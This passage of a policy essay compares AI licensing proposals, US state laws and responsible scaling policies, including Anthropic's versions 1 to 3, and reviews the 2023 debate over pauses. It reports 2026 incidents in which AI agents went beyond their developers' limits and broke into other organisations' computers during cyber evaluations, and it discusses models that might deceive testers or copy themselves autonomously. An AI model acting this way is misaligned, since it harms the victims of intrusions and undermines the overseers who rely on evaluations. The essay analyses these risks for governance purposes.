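Once the model exists, the company applies again, this time for permission to release it. Its own staff and outside experts test what the model can do and how reliably it obeys. Anderljung and colleagues sketched four possible outcomes. A chatbot that knows some school biology would need no special restrictions. An assistant that could read and synthesise the scientific literature as well as a person might be released but closely monitored, perhaps for a year, in case later improvements made it more dangerous. If an assistant could help to invent vaccines but also predict which pathogens would evade them, its developer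 would need strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users. If it could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture, the developer should not release the assistant and should consider deleting it.

The licence holder's duties would continue after release, because users discover abilities that testers missed. The company might repeat a lighter version of the risk assessment every three months and before any large update. It would report incidents and need the legal and technical means to withdraw the model at short notice.

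The proposals are least detailed on how a company would lose its licence. Anderljung and colleagues note that financial regulators can revoke licences, and they suggest denying market access in particularly bad cases. Their example is a company that repeatedly releases models useful to cybercriminals, causes billions of dollars of damage and ignores explicit instructions from the regulator. But they don't set out the grounds for revocation, how much warning a company would get, or whether it could appeal. Revocation also depends on the company being able to switch off the model, and it cannot switch off copies that other people have already downloaded.

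### Developers, models and data centres

People who asked for "AI licences" in 2023 meant at least three different kinds of permission. A licence for a developer resembles a banking licence. The regulator examines the company's security and management, then allows it to train several models under the same licence. Revoking the licence could close the whole business, so a regulator might hesitate to do it over one bad model. A licence for a single model is more like a drug approval. Each decision is narrower, but the regulator has to make many more of them, since companies revise their models every few months.

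In *Governing AI*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2023), called for licences for data centres as well. His blueprint set different rules for applications, models and data centres. Existing law would govern applications, so a bank that used AI to assess mortgages would still be liable if it discriminated by race. The most capable models would need licences for training and release. The data centres where developers tested or deployed those models would need separate licences. To get one, an operator would have to show that it had adequate cybersecurity, physical security and safety systems, and possibly that it complied with export controls.

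The operator would then share intelligence about attempted thefts with the developer and the regulator and, in sensitive cases, check who was using the model. It could help confirm that developers were licensed, and it might report computing use that looked like a large training run. AI systems that controlled designated critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid, could run only in licensed centres, whose operators would be able to intervene if the software's own safeguards failed.

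Data centres are a sensible place to check because a large training run is hard to hide from the firm that supplies the machines. OpenAI developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer in Iowa with more than 10,000 advanced GPUs, which Microsoft had built exclusively for it. But Microsoft was also a major investor in OpenAI, so it would have been policing its own partner. Smith said developers should have several licensed vendors to choose from and could qualify to run their own centres, which helps competition but makes the check less independent.

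### Who proposed what

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) appeared six days after Altman told senators that he supported licensing. Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce it. Governments might also agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improved each year.

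The three did not want these rules to apply below "a significant capability threshold", where they called licences and audits burdensome. They judged the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies. So OpenAI was asking for strict control of future models while defending the unrestricted sale of its current ones. OpenAI's later essay *AI progress and recommendations* makes the same distinction, arguing that AI at about today's level should face minimal additional regulation. By then, "today's" AI was much more capable than GPT-4, so critics can fairly ask whether OpenAI will always place the threshold just above the models it is selling.

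OpenAI's leaders also explained why they did not favour a stop. They expected enormous benefits from superintelligence and thought that preventing it would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail. But an international authority that tracked computing power and energy use would also need a good deal of surveillance.

Microsoft's plan was closer to something a national legislature could enact. Smith endorsed Altman's call and asked for a new agency to run the system. He suggested starting with a compute threshold, because it was available, and replacing it with a capability threshold "in short order". He did not give a number for the compute threshold. Applicants would notify the regulator of large training runs, assess the risks, let internal and external experts test the model, and pass several checkpoints.

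In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that licensing is justified only for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate. They thought that requiring licences for the models of 2023 might burden developers too much relative to the danger. They were more confident about licensing the release of models than their training, but gave good reasons for covering both. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and a company can use a powerful model internally without ever selling it. They wanted immediate investment in safety standards and tests, and more information for regulators. Staff from companies and policy institutes worked on the paper, but it was not a joint demand for licences by those organisations. The 24 listed authors did not necessarily endorse every claim, and some preferred a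 different definition of frontier AI.

Thomas Larsen wanted the government to have stronger powers. In *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk*, a September 2023 essay for the pause debate, he called for institutions that would let the government monitor AI development and stop dangerous projects, though he wrote that he was not advocating an immediate pause. The Center for AI Policy, the Washington advocacy group he co-founded, turned such ideas into a model bill in 2024. The bill would have created a federal agency for frontier AI, sorted systems into tiers of concern and required permits for the higher tiers. It also covered the tracking of advanced chips, legal liability and emergency powers to halt dangerous work, and it dealt more fully than the other plans with how a government would stop something it had already permitted.

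| Proposal | What would need permission | Trigger | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Projects that might lead to superintelligence | Capability or compute, with no figure | An international authority |
| Smith | Training and releasing models; running data centres for them | Compute at first, then capability, with no figure | A new national agency |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Release, and possibly training | Potential for severe harm, with compute as a first guide | Left open |
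| Center for AI Policy (2024 bill) | Work on the systems of greatest concern | Tiers of concern | A new federal agency |
| Framework from Senator Blumenthal's office | Companies developing certain models | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models, or high-risk uses | An independent oversight body |

### The senators' framework and its hearing

The proposal in the last row of the table came closest to legislation, but Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had so far written only an outline. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year. In the text published by his office, companies developing models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence,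 they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants and would have strict rules against conflicts of interest.

This outline combined two of the possible triggers, capability and use, without defining either. It had no compute threshold and did not explain how a company would lose a licence. It was also unclear how much the body could forbid, since registration only records who is doing something. The senators named GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship product, as a model that would need a licence, though OpenAI had argued in May that existing systems should not need one. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that lawmakers would have to define the key terms before anyone could license firms properly.

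Licensing was one of the framework's five parts. The others were legal liability for harm, national security and competition with China, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Anyone who wanted a law about catastrophic risk would have had to advance these other measures too.

The subcommittee discussed the framework on 12 September 2023. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), shows that the three witnesses had little in common. Brad Smith asked for licences for advanced models and for high-risk uses. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need stricter licensing, but dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University who spoke for neither the industry nor the AI safety nonprofits, warned against "half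 measures", by which he meant steps such as audits and certification that are necessary but do not change companies' incentives.

Blumenthal asked whether a licensing system would be sufficient and what powers the new body should have. Smith replied that licences were indispensable in some high-risk cases but could not deal with everything. He compared them to the licence a person needs before driving a car. He said other agencies would still need their own expertise, because nobody wanted to move drug approval from the Food and Drug Administration to an AI regulator. This division of labour was reasonable, but Smith did not say what powers the new body should have.

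Much of the hearing concerned other matters, including deepfakes in elections, foreign propaganda, lost jobs and local newspapers. Hawley pressed Smith to stop children under 18 from using Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Smith said he was not asking for trust, which was why there was a licensing obligation. Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed yet. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, said senators were not nearly ready to write a well-designed bill and would probably take "baby steps". He suggested a law requiring that consumers be told when content came from AI and who owned the system.

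In Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), published the same day, Smith welcomed many of the framework's principles and asked the senators to make more room for the opportunities AI offered, especially in government services. The senators had easily found a powerful company that supported licences, and Nvidia could accept them for some uses, but it was harder to write a rule that specified who needed permission for what.

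### Permission for something nobody knows how to judge

Pause campaigners worried that a licensing office would approve the training runs they wanted to prevent. Bensinger had argued that a capable enough model might deceive its testers, and a licence could make such a model look safe. Hartzog, from outside the AI safety movement, raised a similar problem when he told senators that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails skip the question of whether a particular system should exist. He had biometric surveillance and emotion recognition in mind, but the argument applies at least as well to superintelligence.

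Supporters of licensing could reply that a regulator can refuse a licence. If no developer can show that its model is safe, the regulator grants no licences, and the law acts as a moratorium until one can. Larsen wanted regulators to have the power to slow or stop development for this reason. Anderljung and colleagues likewise thought that a developer should not release a model with severe risks unless it could reduce them with high confidence. Even PauseAI's proposed treaty allowed an agency to approve some training runs.

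The campaigners and the supporters of licensing disagreed mainly about the standard of proof and how far they trusted an agency to keep to it. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that no robust and comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities existed. An agency that opened in 2024 would therefore have had to refuse every large training run or rely on tests that its own supporters considered immature. Companies with billions of dollars invested in the next model would have pressed it to rely on the tests. I don't think the campaigners' fear of a lax agency was paranoid, even though a licensing law could in principle have given them most of what they wanted.

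### Capture by the largest companies

Other critics feared that the companies would write the rules. Smith offered Microsoft's expertise to help governments set the threshold and define what applicants must show. A regulator with few experts would find that offer hard to refuse. The biggest companies could also afford compliance departments, while a newcomer might not be able to apply at all. Hawley told the hearing that Congress had once outsourced social media to the world's largest corporations, with results close to an "unmitigated disaster".

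Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies and that regulators might come to favour the industry. They suggested that the government could subsidise smaller companies' compliance costs, and that regulators could hire independent experts, consult a wide range of interest groups, rotate staff, and make former officials wait before taking jobs in the industry. The measures for regulators are sensible precautions against officials who hope for a better-paid job, but they do less to address another problem, which is that in 2023 most people who knew how to train a frontier model worked for the companies that would need licences. Their suggestion that the government build up its own expertise was the most likely to help.

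A high threshold would also exempt most small companies, but it wouldn't help a start-up that wanted to grow and compete with OpenAI. Anderljung and colleagues also warned that governments might abuse the power to decide who could build advanced AI.

### Open models

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, had given feedback on *Frontier AI Regulation* before it appeared. A few days after publication he answered it with *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, an essay against licensing model development. He argued that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, cannot guarantee what other people will do with it, and that governments should regulate harmful uses rather than the development of models. If they restricted development, the licensed companies would keep the full power of their models while everyone else got limited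 products, and he expected this concentration of power to be more dangerous than open access. He also argued that people need capable AI of their own to defend themselves against those who misuse it.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement in favour of openness on 31 October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. LeCun was among the signatories. The signatories conceded that bad actors can abuse open models, but said the same is true of proprietary ones. They argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power and harm competition.

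Supporters of licensing had two replies. First, OpenAI explicitly wanted to exempt open-source projects below its threshold, and Anderljung and colleagues did not want to license most models either. Second, they thought that regulating the uses of models above the threshold would come too late, because models spread so fast. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted the files on several websites. Stanford researchers then adapted LLaMA for less than $600 to try to imitate ChatGPT, although the result did not match it. Someone who downloads a model can also remove its safeguards without regulators seeing it.

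I don't think these replies fully answer Howard. The publisher of an open model cannot comply with a licence that requires it to monitor users and withdraw the model if necessary. Supporters of licensing could promise open developers plenty of freedom below the licensing threshold, but above it they were asking those developers not to release models openly, at least until a model had proved safe. Whether that is too much to ask depends on how dangerous one expects the largest models to be, and Howard and those he was answering disagreed about that.

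At the hearing, Dally made the more practical objection that AI software can cross the world at the press of a button and that no country or company controls a chokepoint in its development. This contradicted Microsoft's view that data centres were an effective control point. Anderljung and colleagues had also considered the risk that developers would move abroad, and suggested applying the rules to any model offered to people inside the country. Companies that wanted American customers would then have to comply wherever they trained their models. But this would not work on a foreign group that gave its model away.

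### What became law by late 2026

No American state appears to require developers to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. The laws that followed require developers to publish information, report incidents and, in one state, submit to outside audits.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places the most duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and issue a report when they release a new frontier model. They generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It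 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers must register from November. Registration is the closest of these duties to a licence, but it mainly gives the state a record of who is building the models.

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026 to increase transparency and accountability in the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Of the three state measures, only SB 315 requires third-party audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In June the firm expected Governor JB Pritzker to sign the bill soon. Virginia has only told officials to study whether independent organisations could verify AI systems.

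Proposals in Congress have moved in the same direction. Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026), in *US Federal*, describe a 269-page bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, which would require reports and third-party audits from frontier developers, protect whistleblowers and allow civil penalties. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced part of it as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill's main duties are independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Hawley and Blumenthal have also proposed federal oversight of the most advanced systems in a later bill, which PYMNTS contrasted with the White House's preference for minimal regulation.

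The Great American AI Act could make it harder for states to require licences. DLA Piper reports that it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and that it counts anything a developer does before deployment as development. That definition would cover a state requirement for a licence to train a model. The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would leave the existing state laws in place, so its effect on disclosure rules is less certain.

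Audits can reveal a company's carelessness and fines can make it expensive, but neither requires the company to wait for official approval before going ahead. California can punish large developers for breaking their published safety frameworks, but the developers write those frameworks themselves. California's approach draws more on the scaling policies that companies began to publish in autumn 2023 than on that year's licensing proposals.

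## Scaling policies: conditional commitments by the companies

California could ask developers to write their own safety frameworks because several companies had been doing so since Anthropic published the first scaling policy in September 2023. A week later ARC Evals, which had advised Anthropic and is now a separate nonprofit called METR, explained the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* credits Christiano with much of the design. A company could adopt such a policy without waiting for a legislature or its rivals.

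### The five parts

METR used bioweapons to illustrate the design. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably already build a dangerous one. A future chatbot might supply that expertise to people who lack it, for example by guiding a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols.

A scaling policy first sets limits, which are observations that would show that further scaling is or might be unsafe. In this case, a model reaches the limit when it can help with bioweapons. The policy then describes the protections a developer would need to handle such a model safely. The developer would have to prevent anyone, including its own staff, from getting the model to help with bioweapons, and its security would have to be strong enough to stop malicious actors from stealing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Finally, the policy includes evaluations, which are tests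 that catch early warning signs before a model reaches the limit.

The fourth part, the response, depends on which protection is missing. A developer that cannot prevent misuse must not deploy the model, even internally. One that cannot prevent theft must secure the weights as well as it can and stop developing models with such capabilities until its security improves. The last part, accountability, means that outsiders can check whether the developer keeps its commitments, and that the developer doesn't change them hastily or in secret.

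METR thought that some capabilities, such as the ability to cause human extinction or to automate AI research, would need protections far beyond anything available. A developer might then have to commit to an indefinite pause. In principle, a scaling policy could lead to the same outcome as Yudkowsky's total stop, but only after the developer had come close enough to the danger for its tests to detect it.

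### An offer to both sides

METR wanted the design to appeal both to people who sought a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry. It argued that, if the evaluations were accurate enough, both groups should accept a rule that makes developers stop if dangerous capabilities appear and lets them continue if they don't.

This is a good argument to someone who is unsure how close the danger is and trusts the tests, but a weaker one to someone like Bensinger, who expected a capable model to deceive its testers. It also leaves open what a developer should do when the results are ambiguous. A supporter of a moratorium would want training to stop until someone showed it was safe, whereas a sceptic would want it to continue until someone showed it was dangerous. METR acknowledged that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of finding tests that caught early warnings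 without constantly raising false alarms.

In a paragraph revised that October after readers complained, METR also said it was not claiming that voluntary policies would be enough. It hoped that companies would work out the details by trial and error, and that regulators could later use the companies' tests and hire their experienced staff.

### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic (2023) organised its commitments into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by an AI model.

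| Level | Which models | To train and store them | To deploy them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Plainly harmless, such as a chess program | Nothing special | Nothing special |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to matter in practice; Anthropic put its own Claude 2 here | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for ASL-3 warning signs | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, detection of misuse |
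| ASL-3 | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of autonomous replication | Security that most non-state attackers could not break | Experts must try to extract dangerous help and fail |
| ASL-4 | Left undefined until Anthropic was about to train ASL-3 models | Undefined | Undefined |

Anthropic would move a model to ASL-3 if it found either that access to the model substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or that the model had a 50% success rate on a set of tasks it would need to master to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic would count what the model could do after further work costing up to 1% of its training budget, because a thief could afford that much. Safety training wouldn't count in the model's favour, since a thief could remove it for less.

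Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. Effective compute accounts for better methods as well as the amount of computation, so a technique that makes each operation twice as useful doubles a run's effective compute. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If a model crossed the warning line just after passing a test, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next one. That would leave a further factor of 1.5 (six divided by four) for training that continued during testing.

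If a test gave a warning and the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic could apply them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and investigate. It could resume once the measures were in place, or if it concluded the test had been too cautious and wrote a better one. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. It also committed to managing its finances so it could afford a pause.

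Anthropic's board of directors could change the scaling policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance. Anthropic had to publish changes before they took effect, but neither METR nor any government could veto them.

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), its latest tests had been three days late, some had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and those in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it made three changes that were defensible but made the policy easier to comply with. It dropped the fixed buffer, and it extended the three-month interval to six, arguing that frequent deadlines led to rushed tests. It also downgraded the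 original threshold for autonomous replication to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing.

### If rivals carry on

A company that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones. METR therefore suggested that a scaling policy could let a developer continue past its own limits if others were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using this exception and that its scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to acknowledge an immediate risk of catastrophe from AI systems, including its own.

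The disclosure made the clause more than a loophole, because few executives would want to tell a government that their product might cause a catastrophe, and a government that heard this might act. But the clause would apply in exactly the situation that supporters of a moratorium expected, with several companies racing and at least one of them reckless. Those supporters wanted a halt in that situation, and the clause would produce only a warning.

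The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy had a much narrower exception. The company could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic also left other companies' language models out of the baseline when it measured how much risk its own model added. It did this to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which one company's dangerous model becomes an excuse for another's.

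Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released in October 2024, added a footnote allowing the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would still have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In the main text, Anthropic still promised to pause training if the required security was not ready.

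### Version 3.0

By then Anthropic had spent a year presenting its policy as a promise to pause. When the British government asked companies for their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable feature. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

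Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its existing ASL-3 protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do, such as protecting against theft by well-resourced attackers. Anthropic no longer promises to achieve that level of protection on its own.

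Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If all competitors with such models have strong protections, it will delay until it can match them. The first promise resembles the surgical pause that Alexander described, since the length of the delay depends on the leader's advantage.

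Anthropic added other duties in exchange. It must publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks others create anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite in its announcement. The first was that its test results were unclear. Its models had become good enough at biology to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. It had activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 as a precaution, but could hardly persuade other companies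 or governments to act on evidence that left its own staff uncertain.

Its second reason was that Washington had turned against regulation. The third was that no company could meet the highest security standards alone. The research organisation RAND had described the strictest standard as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop scaling policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argued that the old policy had begun to distort the company's judgement, because crossing the next threshold could have forced a pause of years, which put pressure on the people deciding whether a model had crossed it. He also wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of scaling policies. He had hoped that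 they would push companies to build safeguards, give regulators something to copy and produce agreement about the risks. He cited METR's clause about rivals as evidence, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

This argument has some merit, because the policy did push Anthropic to build systems that block dangerous questions about biology, and Karnofsky doubts that the company would have made them as robust without it. But people outside the company could hardly have known that a pause was a side issue when Anthropic had told a government that a pause was perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

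The chief complaint was about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying, in almost every conversation on the subject, that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. According to the LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's post, Yudkowsky said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader there asked where he had called it empty in advance.

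Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, was more worried about the state of the science. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), he told TIME that Anthropic believed it had to go into "triage mode" because methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities.

Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they reacted badly to the new version at first, because it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. As they studied it, they came to think that admitting the constraint was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not honour, or using the escape clause and then playing down the danger. They still worried that other companies would weaken their policies without becoming more open, and that Anthropic would be assessing itself.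 They also thought that if only collective action could solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

That last criticism matters most for the advocates' disagreement. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". If he was right, those who wanted governments to bind every developer had a better case than those who wanted safety to depend on companies stopping voluntarily.

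### The company pauses of 2026

Six months later, companies stopped some of their training. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, in which models learn by trial and error, for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

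Incidents seem to have prompted most of these decisions. AI agents had gone beyond the limits their developers set, and some had broken into other organisations' computers. METR's investigation of OpenAI's case and Anadolu Agency's report on Anthropic's both describe break-ins during cybersecurity evaluations. These tests had themselves become dangerous, although scaling policies rely on testing to reveal danger before it does harm.

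One decision looks more like the result of a scaling policy. Reuters reported in August that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities, and that it had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. OpenAI announced this less than a month after it had linked its agents to a serious attack, so it is hard to know what it would have done based on the tests alone. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at the critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model with restrictions.

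Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors, and an incident does not trigger them. In April the company clarified that it was free to pause even when the policy did not require it, and it appears to have done so in the summer. These pauses show that leading companies can interrupt valuable work for a few weeks without an international agreement. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop for months because of a worrying test result, before anything had gone wrong.

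### One training run under each demand

Suppose that on 1 October 2023 a developer is about to start a run with ten times GPT-4's compute. A common estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new run would take 2 × 10²⁶. On 25,000 A100 chips working at their rated speed, it would last about 42 weeks. (Real runs are slower.)

| Demand | When the developer must first stop or ask | What would let it continue | Who decides |
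|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | Before starting | Six months or more, and agreed safety protocols | Companies jointly, or governments |
| Total stop | Before starting | Nothing planned | Governments |
| Licence | Before starting, and again before release | Evidence that satisfies the regulator | A public authority |
| Scaling policy | When a test gives a warning | Protections that match the danger | The developer |

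The six-month minimum in the Future of Life Institute's letter had expired on 22 September, so under that minimum the developer could go ahead. If a new six-month pause began on 1 October, the run could not start before April 2024. The developer would then have to follow whatever safety protocols the companies and outside experts had written in the meantime, but the letter set no limit on the size of the run.

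A total stop would prevent the run, and Yudkowsky's version would also take away the developer's chips. Later proposals set numerical limits. The run would use 20 times the compute allowed by PauseAI's 2024 threshold, which GPT-4 would have exceeded by a factor of two. It would also use 20,000 times the limit for unapproved training in the draft treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

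A licensing authority would want to see the developer's security, risk assessment and forecasts before training began. It might approve the whole run. If it instead applied the kind of multiple that Anderljung and colleagues suggested, and set it at three, the developer could at first train only up to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Once the regulator judged that model safe, the limit would rise to 1.8 × 10²⁶, just short of the planned 2 × 10²⁶. The developer would need a third run to reach that level, and further permission to release the result. Under the much milder executive order that Biden signed at the end of October 2023, the developer would have had to tell the government about the run, which was twice the size of the reporting threshold, but could have gone ahead.

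A developer with a scaling policy like Anthropic's first one could start immediately. If it had last tested a model at GPT-4's level, the next compute-based test would come after a fourfold increase, at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in about week 17. The one after that would come at 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the whole run would use, so compute alone would require only one test during training. If the developer's methods had become twice as efficient since GPT-4, it would have to test at 4 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in about weeks 8 and 34. The three-month rule would add tests in about weeks 13, 26 and 39 if the developer counted from the start of the run.

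Nobody can know what those tests would have found. In September 2023 Anthropic saw a real risk that the next generation of models would need ASL-3 protections. According to the EA Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, its first model to trigger them was Claude 4 Opus in May 2025. If no test showed a need for stronger protections, the developer would finish the run in the summer of 2024 without asking anyone's permission.

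## The October 2023 dispute over scaling policies

In October 2023, a few weeks after Anthropic published its scaling policy, AI safety advocates began arguing in public about whether to support a policy that might let a developer finish such a run. They argued mainly on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and most of the main participants had a stake in the answer.

### A condition for resuming

Evan Hubinger opened the exchange in mid-October with *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023). He was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped draft its scaling policy, which he disclosed at the top. He had previously spent three years at MIRI, whose leaders wanted a total stop.

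Hubinger thought pause campaigners were usefully building public support but had no coherent policy to offer. Anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop presumably has some idea of what would end it. He advised campaigners to write that condition into a scaling policy, then press companies and governments to adopt the policy. He thought even a total stop would most likely come about this way, through a scaling policy whose conditions were practically impossible to meet.

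He thought testers could already measure dangerous capabilities reliably with enough care, but nobody yet had a good safety test to show whether a model would try to do harm. Companies would therefore begin by promising to stop when a model reached certain capabilities. Whether a model would try to seize power would not matter much while it was too weak to succeed. For stronger models, the policies would openly leave the safety test unspecified.

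Governments would then turn the promises into law. If researchers had learned to examine a model's inner workings by the time regulators needed a test the promises had left unspecified, that test would check whether the developer understood its own model. Otherwise, companies would have to stop scaling and put their resources into that research. Hubinger offered this as one way things could go well, not as a forecast.

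Hubinger also saw political advantages. Like ARC Evals, he expected sceptics to accept a conditional rule, and he thought companies and governments would give up possible future gains more readily than present ones. He expected each success to make the next easier, citing research that American presidents seem to gain influence, rather than use it up, when they get a law through Congress. He also thought governments were good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of companies had accepted a safety standard and the rest were pressing ahead without one.

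Hubinger claimed that nobody liked the six-month pause. One reader defended it in the comments on *RSPs are pauses done right*. The reader agreed that the conditions for ending a pause might well resemble a scaling policy, but wanted scaling to stop until such policies had wide international acceptance. If every tenfold increase in compute carried even a 1% risk of extinction, the reader reasoned, each would kill 80 million people in expectation (1% of eight billion). Another commenter wanted scaling to resume only once scientists had a much clearer idea of how to build such AI systems without a large risk of extinction. This condition had to stay vague because nobody could yet turn it into a benchmark.

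This answers the charge of vagueness well, because Hubinger's plan had the same gap. He did not specify the safety test for the most dangerous models, and the campaigners could not say exactly what would end their pause. Neither side knew what proof of safety would look like, and they disagreed over whether training should continue in the meantime.

### The charge of lying

Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour were much angrier about scaling policies. Leahy ran Conjecture, an AI company campaigning for a halt. On 24 October the two published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*.

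Leahy and Alfour wrote that they kept meeting people in AI safety who privately wanted to stop progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people). These people thought a stop was infeasible and feared that asking for one would damage their credibility, so they supported milder measures and avoided saying anything strictly false. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, because it predictably led others to believe something untrue. They also thought this behavior made their own work harder. When they argued for a stop, people told them that they were a minority even within AI safety and that other experts had found an acceptable way to continue.

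They had some evidence for the last point. ARC Evals had presented scaling policies as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Amodei went further on a podcast on 6 October, in remarks that a reader copied into the comments on Hubinger's essay. He expressed some sympathy for people who found AI frightening, but said of a pause, "that extreme position doesn't make much sense to me either". Anyone who heard only this would think a pause was a fringe idea among people worried about AI.

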